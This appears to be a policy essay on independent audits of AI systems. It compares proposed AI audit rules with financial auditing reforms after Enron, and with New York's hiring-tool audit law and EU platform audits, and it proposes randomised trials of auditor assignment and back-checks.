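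An AI version of the Gujarat experiment should test the reforms separately. Hiring tools are a better place to begin than frontier models because there are many more of them. A city or state that requires audits could assign auditors at random to half the tools and let vendors choose for the other half. Within each half, it could announce back-checks for a random half of the tools. The fee, the auditors' access and the audit criteria would stay the same throughout. Some vendors with assigned auditors could pay them directly and others through a pool, which would test Brundage's rule.

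The criteria would need a pass mark, because auditors have less reason to skew results when no tool can fail. New York's hiring law has none. At the end, a separate team would repeat a random sample of audits in every group, including those where nobody expected a check. The main outcome would be how often auditors had passed a tool that should have failed. Measuring the tools again six months later would show whether vendors had fixed anything.

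If the whole package cut false passes from 29 per cent to about 5 per cent, as it did in Gujarat, roughly 40 audits in each group would usually be enough to detect the change (with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level). If one element achieved only half that reduction, detecting it would take about 200 audits in each group. Testing whether random assignment and back-checks work much better together would take even more, up to four times as many. A single city may not have enough tools to audit, so several jurisdictions might have to share a trial design.

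There are too few frontier developers to randomise by company, but each one commissions several evaluations. For every new model, an independent body could assign evaluators to a random half of the planned outside tests and let the developer choose evaluators for the rest. A government institute or another evaluator would then repeat some tests from each half on the same version of the model. Results can differ for reasons other than leniency, such as the software around the model or the number of tokens it may use, so the two teams would need to agree on a set-up and a margin of error beforehand. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the repeated result. If the errors of evaluators chosen by the developer mostly favoured the developer, and those of assigned evaluators didn't, that would be strong evidence of leniency.

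Evaluators who know about the trial may become more careful in all their work, as some auditors in Gujarat apparently did after a back-check, and this would make the reforms look weaker than they are. If evaluators chosen by developers still did noticeably worse, there would be a good case for taking that choice away from developers. If back-checks closed the gap without random assignment, developers could keep choosing their evaluators, and regulators could spend the money on repeat tests. If evaluators were equally accurate however they got the work, even without back-checks, the case for a levy would be much weaker, and the money would probably do more good spent on better access or more skilled staff.

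## Whether finance's rules on auditors made audits better

Legislators have started writing rules for AI auditors, although nobody has yet run a trial of such rules. Many of the rules borrow from financial auditing, which went through a major reform after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001.

### Enron and the reforms of 2002

Enron used partnerships to hide debt and inflate profits, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen also did some of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

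Andersen's staff later shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, cites Andersen in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* to show that one fraud can destroy an auditor, and presents that risk as a reason to trust auditors. But Andersen wasn't strict with Enron even after another client, Waste Management, admitted in 1998 to overstating its profits by more than $1 billion.

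Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. An audit committee of independent directors, rather than managers, now hires and pays the auditor. An audit firm may no longer sell an audit client bookkeeping, internal auditing, the design of financial computer systems or several other services, but it may still give tax advice if the committee approves. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over after five years, though the firm can stay. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year.

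The act also created a public inspection board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to replace a system in which the big firms reviewed one another. Under that system, Deloitte had given Andersen's quality controls a clean report weeks after Enron went bankrupt.

These changes took effect at almost the same time, as the reforms in the Gujarat pollution experiment did, so comparing audits before and after 2002 can't show which ones helped. Researchers have had to look for cases where one rule applied and another didn't, or where a rule took effect for some companies earlier than others.

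### How researchers infer audit quality

Financial researchers almost never get to repeat an audit. They infer its quality from traces that it leaves in public data.

| Proxy | What researchers count | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements | Corrections to accounts that a company has already published | Errors that nobody finds don't count |
| Abnormal accruals | Profit not yet received in cash, beyond what a model predicts | Fast growth can look like manipulation |
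| Going-concern warnings | How often auditors doubt that a weak company will survive the next year | More warnings may mean more caution, not better judgement |
| Market reactions | How far share prices move on news of profits | Investors may trust accounts that are false |

A restatement is good evidence that an earlier audit missed something, but the number of restatements also depends on how thoroughly people check the accounts afterwards. Suppose auditors miss serious errors in 100 sets of accounts, and later checks find 10 per cent of them. Researchers count 10 restatements. If a reform cuts the missed errors to 60 but later checks now find 20 per cent, researchers count 12, and audits appear to have got worse.

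Accruals are the part of profit that a company has recorded but not yet received or paid in cash, such as a sale on credit. Managers who want to inflate profits often do so through accruals, because these rest on estimates. In a simplified version of the usual model, accruals = a + b × (growth in sales) + c × (property and equipment) + residual, with everything measured as a share of total assets. Researchers estimate a, b and c from similar companies and treat a large residual as a sign of manipulation. If the model predicts accruals of 4 per cent of assets and a company reports 7 per cent, the extra 3 per cent is called "abnormal". It could be fraud that the auditor let through, or a good year that the model failed to predict.

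To study market reactions, researchers compare the size of a surprise in profits with the change in the share price. If investors believe the accounts more, the same surprise should move the price further. This measures investors' confidence in the audit, which can rise even if the audit doesn't improve.

Aobdia (2019), in *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?*, tested 15 measures of audit quality used by academics against confidential inspections of the audits. Restatements, audit fees and how often companies narrowly avoided reporting a loss tracked the inspectors' judgements, but most measures based on accruals did not. Although inspectors can also be wrong, this result is a reason to give less weight to findings that rest on accruals alone.

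### Limits on consulting

The ban on consulting is based on the assumption that auditors who earn a lot from selling a client other services will audit that client leniently. American companies first had to disclose these fees in 2001, so researchers could test the assumption on data from before the ban.

*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined more than 1,100 companies in financial distress and found no relationship between an auditor's fees, whether consulting or total, and its likelihood of issuing a first-time warning that the company might not survive. Such a warning can hasten a company's failure, so clients have a strong reason to resist it. If consulting fees bought leniency, auditors with larger fees should have issued fewer warnings. The researchers suggested that auditors feared lawsuits and a damaged reputation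 more than losing the fees.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) used the same kind of disclosures and reached the opposite conclusion in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*. Companies that bought relatively more non-audit services had larger abnormal accruals and were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts. But Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that most of the link with accruals disappeared once they adjusted for each company's performance.

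Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) used restatements, which makes their study more persuasive. With confidential fee data from large audit firms, they found no consistent link between restatements and fees for either internal auditing or the design of financial systems, two of the services that Congress banned. Clients that bought more tax services from their auditors had fewer restatements, possibly because the auditors learned things from the tax work that helped with the audit.

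On balance, these studies found little evidence that consulting fees corrupted the typical audit, but they can't rule out that the fees corrupted a few. If consulting had ruined one audit in 500, a sample of 1,100 companies would contain about two such cases, too few to stand out. Even a few could matter, since Enron alone cost investors tens of billions of dollars. The ban was also meant to protect investors' trust, because they may distrust an auditor who earns more from consulting than from auditing even if the audit is sound.

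The findings are less reassuring for AI. If DeFond and colleagues are right, auditors held firm because they feared lawsuits. Investors have often sued accounting firms over failed audits, but AI evaluators have little comparable history of liability. An evaluator who also helps a developer build its safeguards would face the same temptation as Andersen, with less risk of being sued.

### Rotation of partners and firms

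An auditor who has approved a client's accounts for years may find it awkward to admit they were wrong. Rotation brings in someone with no past approvals to defend, but it loses what the previous auditor had learned.

*Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses unusually direct evidence. Chinese audit firms reported each client's pre-audit accounts to the government, so the researchers could see when auditors had made clients change them. Auditors required more changes in the outgoing partner's last year and in the incoming partner's first year. The increase under the incoming partner is consistent with a fresh look at the accounts. The increase under the outgoing partner suggests that partners become more careful when they know a colleague will soon go through their work. More changes could also mean that clients had prepared worse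 accounts, but they had no obvious reason to do so in exactly those two years.

American evidence conflicts with this. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), using data from the inspection board, found no general decline in audit quality over a partner's five-year term, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. Audits also took more hours after a change of partner. Perhaps rotation leads to more problems being found where auditors had been letting more through, but the two studies also used different measures.

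Changing the whole audit firm is a more drastic step, which Italy has required since the 1970s. Auditors there serve three-year terms, up to a maximum of three. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, found that auditors were stricter in the last term, when they could no longer be reappointed. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of firm than later.

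Both studies found better results late in an auditor's tenure but explained them differently. The 2016 study attributed them to the auditor no longer trying to please the client, and the 2015 study to the auditor having learned the client's business. If the first explanation is right, a single long term without renewal would keep the benefit with fewer changes of firm. If the second is right, frequent rotation is harmful. Both studies relied on accruals, so neither settles the matter.

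The European Union adopted mandatory rotation of audit firms in 2014, generally after ten years, while the United States considered it and decided against it. A ten-year limit would hardly matter for frontier AI, because none of today's chatbots existed ten years ago. With a short limit, AI developers would soon run out of qualified firms. Changing the lead assessor within a firm would be cheaper, and the Chinese evidence suggests that just announcing the change in advance might make the outgoing assessor more careful.

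### Public inspection

The inspection board reads the working papers for a sample of each firm's audits, and it mostly picks audits that look risky. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

The board also inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but for years China and several European countries refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls more often, and their clients showed fewer signs of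 manipulating earnings. The two groups hadn't differed in this way before inspections began, so any other differences between the countries could explain the result only if they appeared at the same time as the inspections.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compared American companies already under oversight with those not yet under it. Oversight reached companies at different dates, depending on when the board began to inspect their auditor and when their financial year ended. Once it had begun, share prices reacted more strongly to the same surprise in profits, and trading volumes after annual reports rose. Investors evidently trusted the accounts more. Taken with Lamoreaux's finding that auditors behaved differently, this is the best evidence for any of the 2002 reforms.

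Registration and inspection also drove out weak auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing public companies after the act, and that they had been worse auditors on average than the small firms that stayed. Similar requirements could help in AI, but there are so few qualified evaluators that losing even a handful of good ones to paperwork would be harmful.

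Inspection works less well when the auditor knows what the inspectors will look at. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, partly through people it had hired from the board, and revised some of the working papers. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Inspection also hasn't eliminated bad audits. In 2023 the board found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits it examined, though that figure overstates the rate across all audits because inspectors pick audits that are more likely to have problems.

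In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator that supervises it. Senate rules on budget bills blocked the provision. The board's chair left at the SEC's request, and the SEC approved a smaller 2026 budget for the board. Legislators who want to copy the board face a similar risk, because even a rule backed by good evidence can lose political support.

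### Wirecard

In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash in the Philippines probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade. Germany already limited auditors' consulting work, required audit partners to rotate, capped a firm's tenure at ten years and had a public watchdog for auditors. These measures did not expose the fraud in time. The watchdog's head lost his job after disclosing that he had traded Wirecard shares.

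Auditors normally ask a client's bank directly to confirm the balance, but for several years EY relied on confirmations that came through a trustee. This basic check might have exposed the missing money much earlier. Journalists at the *Financial Times* and a special investigation by KPMG raised the alarm before EY did. In 2023 the watchdog fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients. EY survived, so an auditor should not normally expect to collapse as Andersen did.

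The fraud shows that an auditor can satisfy every rule on independence and still accept the client's evidence too easily. An AI evaluator makes a similar mistake if it takes a developer's word that the model it tested is the one customers use. One fraud can't show that the rules are useless, though, since nobody knows how many others they prevented.

### What AI law has copied

AI law has taken much from finance's rules about the relationship between auditor and client, and much less from its system of inspection.

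| Measure | Is an audit compulsory? | Who qualifies | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts of American public companies | Yes | Registered accounting firms | A public inspection board |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | A competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | No designated body |
| California SB 813 | No | Bodies designated by the state | The state, through annual reports and suspension |
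| California AB 1405 | No | Anyone on a state register | The state, when it investigates an alleged violation |
| EU code of practice | For companies that sign, with exceptions | Skilled evaluators with secure systems | No designated body |
| White House accord | No, but six companies have promised one | Not defined | No designated body |

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with revenue above $500 million. The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with its main duties under the act, which include following its own published safety framework.

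Several of its rules resemble those in financial auditing. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer can require auditors to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

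The act doesn't require a change of auditor or lead partner, or say which services an auditor may sell to the same client. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so a court might decide that the phrase covers a large consulting contract, or only shares and loans. It is also unclear whether the phrase covers support in kind. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. Such credits aren't income, and an investigator needs them to query the model, but the developer can still limit an investigation by deciding how many to give.

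No one in Illinois has the job of inspecting the auditors. The act's fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, fall on developers. The state has a right to read the audit report only "with redactions", which the developer makes, whereas the financial inspection board can read an auditor's full working papers. Companies also influenced the rules for their auditors. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, amendments on auditors' qualifications and the content of audits answered concerns from Anthropic, among others. Those amendments may have made the rules more workable, and they don't show that the rules are weak.

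California began by regulating the auditors through SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, handling of conflicts of interest and freedom from control by the companies it assesses. The agency must also have procedures for suspending a designation over conflicts, false statements, poor records or weak cybersecurity. A designated organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, provided the payment doesn't depend on the findings. It must report each year on its methods and funding sources.

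These powers could amount to real supervision, but the law doesn't require the agency to repeat auditors' tests or read their working papers. The agency must also convene working groups on standards, with members including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Sarbanes-Oxley put a stricter limit on the influence of the profession it regulated, allowing accountants only two of the inspection board's five seats.

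Developers don't have to use a designated organisation, and a California Senate press release calls the framework voluntary. They have some incentive to use one, because a court may consider the audit as evidence if someone later sues over harm. However, Illinois law doesn't mention California's designations, so a developer could meet its duty in Illinois with an auditor that California had refused to designate.

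The companion measure, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors and, according to the Transparency Coalition, bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. According to a digest published by CalMatters, the bill lets the state investigate alleged violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. An inspector who acts only on complaints will miss cases where auditor and client are both content with a lenient report. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in LegiList's *AB 1405*, also restricted audits of a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. Sarbanes-Oxley has a one-year rule too, but it covers people who move from the audit firm to the client.

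Connecticut's pilot scheme is voluntary too. The two federal bills proposed in the summer of 2026 would have the Commerce Department or its testing centre license auditors. If Congress passes a law with equivalent audits, Illinois would let developers follow it instead of the state's own rules.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks agree to have independent outsiders evaluate those models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The second exception is realistic given the shortage of evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help the supply grow. The code calls for evaluators with expertise and good security, but it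 creates no body to license or inspect them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on frontier AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that each company promises four layers of control. The company will monitor its models during training and use, an internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor will assess it independently, and a committee of independent directors will receive everyone's reports and make sure that problems get fixed.

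The accord's arrangement resembles the one Sarbanes-Oxley requires for company accounts, but it leaves open whether managers or directors choose the auditor. The 2002 act requires independent directors to hire and pay the auditor. The accord's clause on auditors, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), has the company "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator".

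The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was hard for someone to get into such complex models. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start.

In December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the same day, they are to form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish.

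A company will write the standards that its auditor will check, and it must hire the auditor at least a month before those standards are due. This might work well if the auditor uses the time to criticise the drafts. But an auditor that helps to write them will later be judging its own advice, as Andersen did when it took on Enron's internal auditing.

The sharpest criticism of the accord has come from the audit industry. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. An audit firm might examine only a narrow set of safeguards that it had helped design, and customers might take its favourable report as approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure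 of commercial ties, published methods and independent review of assessors' work.

Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain business from rules that favoured accredited firms. The objection is still correct, as anyone can check by reading the accord's clause on auditors, which contains no such rules. The remedies deserve more scrutiny, because accreditation would help firms that already have it. Audit firms are less likely to ask for a public inspector with access to their working papers, but the evidence from finance is strongest for that remedy.

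### Where the analogy fails

Financial auditors measure errors in money, so they can add a $2 million error in one account to a $3 million error in another and compare the total with the company's profit to decide whether it matters. An AI auditor who finds that a model gives some help with cyberattacks and discriminates slightly against older job applicants can't add the two together, and nobody has agreed how much of either is too much.

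Accountants also have shared rules on what a company must report. Illinois wants AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from accounting, but AI has no settled equivalent. Much of the audit will compare a developer's conduct with its own promises. The act specifies which topics developers' frameworks must cover but lets developers decide how strict to be. A developer that promises ten demanding safety tests and completes nine will therefore get a worse report than one that promises three easy tests and completes all three.

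The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument against AB 1405. Its witness called the bill premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards, and warned that a register would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust, Citizen Portal reported. But a duty to have audits can come before standards and create the demand for them. Congress began requiring independent audits of companies selling securities in 1933, and American accountants adopted their ten generally accepted auditing standards only in the late 1940s. This is only a partial precedent for AI, because auditors in 1933 already had a common unit and centuries of bookkeeping to build on.

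Some of that work has begun in AI. Desai describes a new service that combines a standard examination of security controls with technical tests repeated every quarter. It comes from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service could give buyers a consistent way to compare AI agents. But regulators won't learn from it how much catastrophic risk is tolerable, a question auditors can't answer on their own.

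Financial audits also differ from AI audits in timing. A company's annual accounts describe a year that has ended, while a developer may change its model the week after an audit. Accounting errors tend to surface eventually, when a company runs out of cash, so researchers can count restatements, but a dangerous ability that an AI auditor missed may never surface, or may surface only when it contributes to a disaster.

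AI audits are easier to study in one respect, though. A developer can store the exact version of the model an auditor examined, along with the test software, so another team can rerun the tests years later, whereas nobody can go back and count Wirecard's cash as it stood in 2018. Researchers could then measure errors directly instead of relying on the weak proxies that financial researchers use.

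The hiring-tool trial outlined earlier, which would announce back-checks for a random half of the tools, would also help show whether inspection works for AI audits too. To test the effect of consulting, Illinois could require developers to disclose what else they buy from their auditors, as American companies have done since 2001, and researchers could check whether errors rise with those fees. To test rotation, each new lead assessor could rerun part of the predecessor's work on the stored model. Many corrections in the first year would support rotation, while many new mistakes would suggest that the loss of experience outweighs the benefit of a fresh look.

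Researchers could answer these questions only slowly from frontier audits alone. If six developers were each audited once a year, it would take more than 13 years to reach 80 audits, roughly the number needed to detect an effect as large as the one in Gujarat. Comparing the separate tests within each audit would give researchers more data, but not as much as the same number of independent tests would, because tests by the same auditor tend to share the same faults.

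## Whether a published procedure improves an audit or makes it easier to pass

The rules that AI law has borrowed from finance mostly concern the auditor. Advocates of AI auditing also claim that a regular, transparent procedure improves an audit, whoever carries it out. Critics reply that a company can prepare for a procedure it knows in advance.

Making an audit public can improve it or make it easier to pass, depending on which parts are public. There are three such parts: the criteria, such as the amount of pollution a car may emit; the test, meaning the exact questions, data or conditions the auditor will use; and the results. A company that knows the criteria knows what to improve, but if it also knows the test, it can pass by improving only what the test measures. Public results help customers and regulators, but they give a company that expects bad results a reason to avoid the audit.

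### New York's formula

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, fixes the calculation in advance and makes employers publish the results. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the impact ratio for a tool that selects applicants as the ratio of selection rates described earlier. For a tool that only scores applicants, the auditor finds the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, then divides each share by the highest one.

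A full audit reports 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations of the two. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, and must state how many applicants were of unknown sex or race. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The employer posts a summary on its website and gives applicants ten business days' notice before using the tool.

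Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so it doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of official answers to common questions. Other laws still forbid discrimination. One worked example in the city's rule is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", with an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with that result could comply with Local Law 144 by publishing it and continuing to use the tool.

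In practice, many employers aim for a ratio of 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, federal agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group.

A fixed formula makes an audit cheap and lets another auditor repeat it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing firm, Eticas.ai, built to run the law's tests. They also found problems with the required metrics and data.

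But auditors don't always apply even this formula in the same way. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, published in 44 reports. In 54 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because it divides every rate by the highest one. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

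### What the formula can hide

Suppose that two employers use the same hiring tool, and an auditor combines their data.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 450 of 900 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 510 of 1,000 (51%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 0.94 |

Employer B selects women half as often as men, but it may publish the pooled ratio of 0.94. The city's rule lets an employer rely on pooled data if it gave its own data to the auditor, as Employer B did, or has never used the tool before. The employers needn't be hiring for similar jobs, so one could be filling warehouse posts and the other legal ones. The rule doesn't require an employer to publish its own ratio beside the pooled one.

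Pooling has a legitimate purpose, since an employer with only 12 applicants from a group can't calculate a reliable ratio for that group. The city could keep that benefit by requiring both figures wherever an employer has enough applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from HireVue seemed to contain results from the same analyses.

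Using the median can also hide disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women reach an interview at a third of the rate men do. Employers commonly choose their own cut-offs, and the required calculation for scoring tools does not account for them.

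Missing data can matter even more. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 per cent of audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. To see how much this could change the results, they calculated the lowest and highest rates possible for each group:

selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. The sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 36 in 150, or 24 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.43.

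In the real audits that disclosed the number of unknowns, 70 per cent of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under this deliberately extreme assumption. The figure was 28 per cent under the assumption that the unknown applicants belonged to each group in the same proportions as the known ones. Even the lower figure is high enough that a ratio just above 0.8 is not reassuring.

An auditor can also use invented "test data" if an employer has too little data of its own, and the city sets no requirements for how to produce it. About 16 per cent of reports used test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores are unrelated to an applicant's sex or race, so in a large sample they give ratios close to 1, regardless of how the tool would have scored the applicants.

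### Who publishes

Few employers publish an audit. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Eighteen employers had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report.

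These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions, such as a human's. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it didn't apply to them. An employer without a report might have no such tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell which explanation is true.

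One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. The law had changed the employer's behaviour without producing an audit, so counting audit reports would not capture this effect. Whether the change helped applicants depends on how biased the human reviewers were, which nobody audits.

Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. A low ratio on a public website could become evidence in a discrimination case, whereas the maximum fine for a single continuing violation of Local Law 144 is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues found were that low.

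In a larger and later sample, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of audits. The two results are closer than they look, because a full audit has 23 ratios. If about 2 per cent of ratios are low and the low ones are scattered at random, roughly four in ten full audits would contain at least one. The larger sample shows that many employers and vendors publish unflattering figures, but not how many others kept theirs private.

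New York let employers decide when the law applied and which data to use. These were easier ways to avoid a bad result than gaming the formula, so employers had little need to game it. New York's experience is therefore better evidence against giving employers those choices than against public criteria.

### Checking the checkers

In December 2025, auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of the city's enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75 per cent never reached the right department.

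Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that operators told one caller to complain to the employer. They also report that the city took the 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Its review could therefore find faults only among employers that had published an audit, and it relied on outsiders to find even those.

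Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues examined. The firm could gain work from stricter enforcement, though stricter reviewers might also question its own reports.

The city accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised closer reviews of published audits, more help from its technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to fully investigate the 17 potential violations the state auditors had identified, so nobody knows how many were real. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the city no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state auditors concluded that the city had this power and rarely used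 it.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies that the department has a larger budget, more staff, a new data analysis division and, since early 2026, a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the areas under scrutiny and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. A useful study would collect employers' own selection data, including from employers that say the audit law doesn't cover them.

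### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves far more to the auditor. Article 37 requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for yearly audits of their compliance with duties such as assessing the risks their services pose to elections and to children. Few of these duties set a numerical standard. The European Commission's detailed rules, adopted in 2023, require the auditor to define criteria and a materiality threshold for each duty. Before the audit starts, the platform must hand over the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance.

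The first reports came out in late 2024. EY audited the services of Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, FTI Consulting audited X and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. The auditors all had to use the same three verdicts, from positive to negative, but without shared criteria the same verdict can mean different things. For example, platforms must handle users' complaints "in a timely manner". One auditor might accept a platform's own target of seven days while another might insist on two, so a platform that took five days would pass the first audit and fail the second.

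The overall opinion can also hide large differences between platforms, because it must be negative if the auditor reaches a negative conclusion on even one duty. If auditors examined 50 duties at each of two platforms, a platform that failed on one duty and a platform that failed on 25 would both get a negative overall opinion. Readers who want to compare platforms have to read the separate conclusions and the criteria behind each one.

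Auditors can read each other's reports, because platforms must publish them with confidential material removed. An auditor who sees that a rival set a stricter test would have to justify using a weaker one. That might gradually lead auditors to converge on demanding criteria, but they might also converge on whatever most platforms can pass, since the platforms choose and pay them. The Commission could prevent this by setting minimum criteria for the duties that are easiest to measure, such as response times, and leaving the rest to auditors' judgement.

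### Longer reports in finance

Accountants have tested whether telling readers more about an audit improves it. For decades, the auditor's report on a British company was a page or two of largely standard text. From 2013, auditors of companies with a premium listing in London had to describe the main risks of misstatement, the materiality threshold they used and the scope of their work.

Two studies of the UK's expanded auditor's report had different results. Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Adopting an Expanded Auditor's Report in the United Kingdom*, found no significant effect on audit quality, audit fees or investors' reaction to the reports. Reid, Carcello and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Auditor Report Changes on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Costs*, found that companies' accounts improved with no detectable increase in audit costs. Abnormal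 accruals fell, fewer companies just met analysts' forecasts, and share prices reacted more strongly to surprises in profits.

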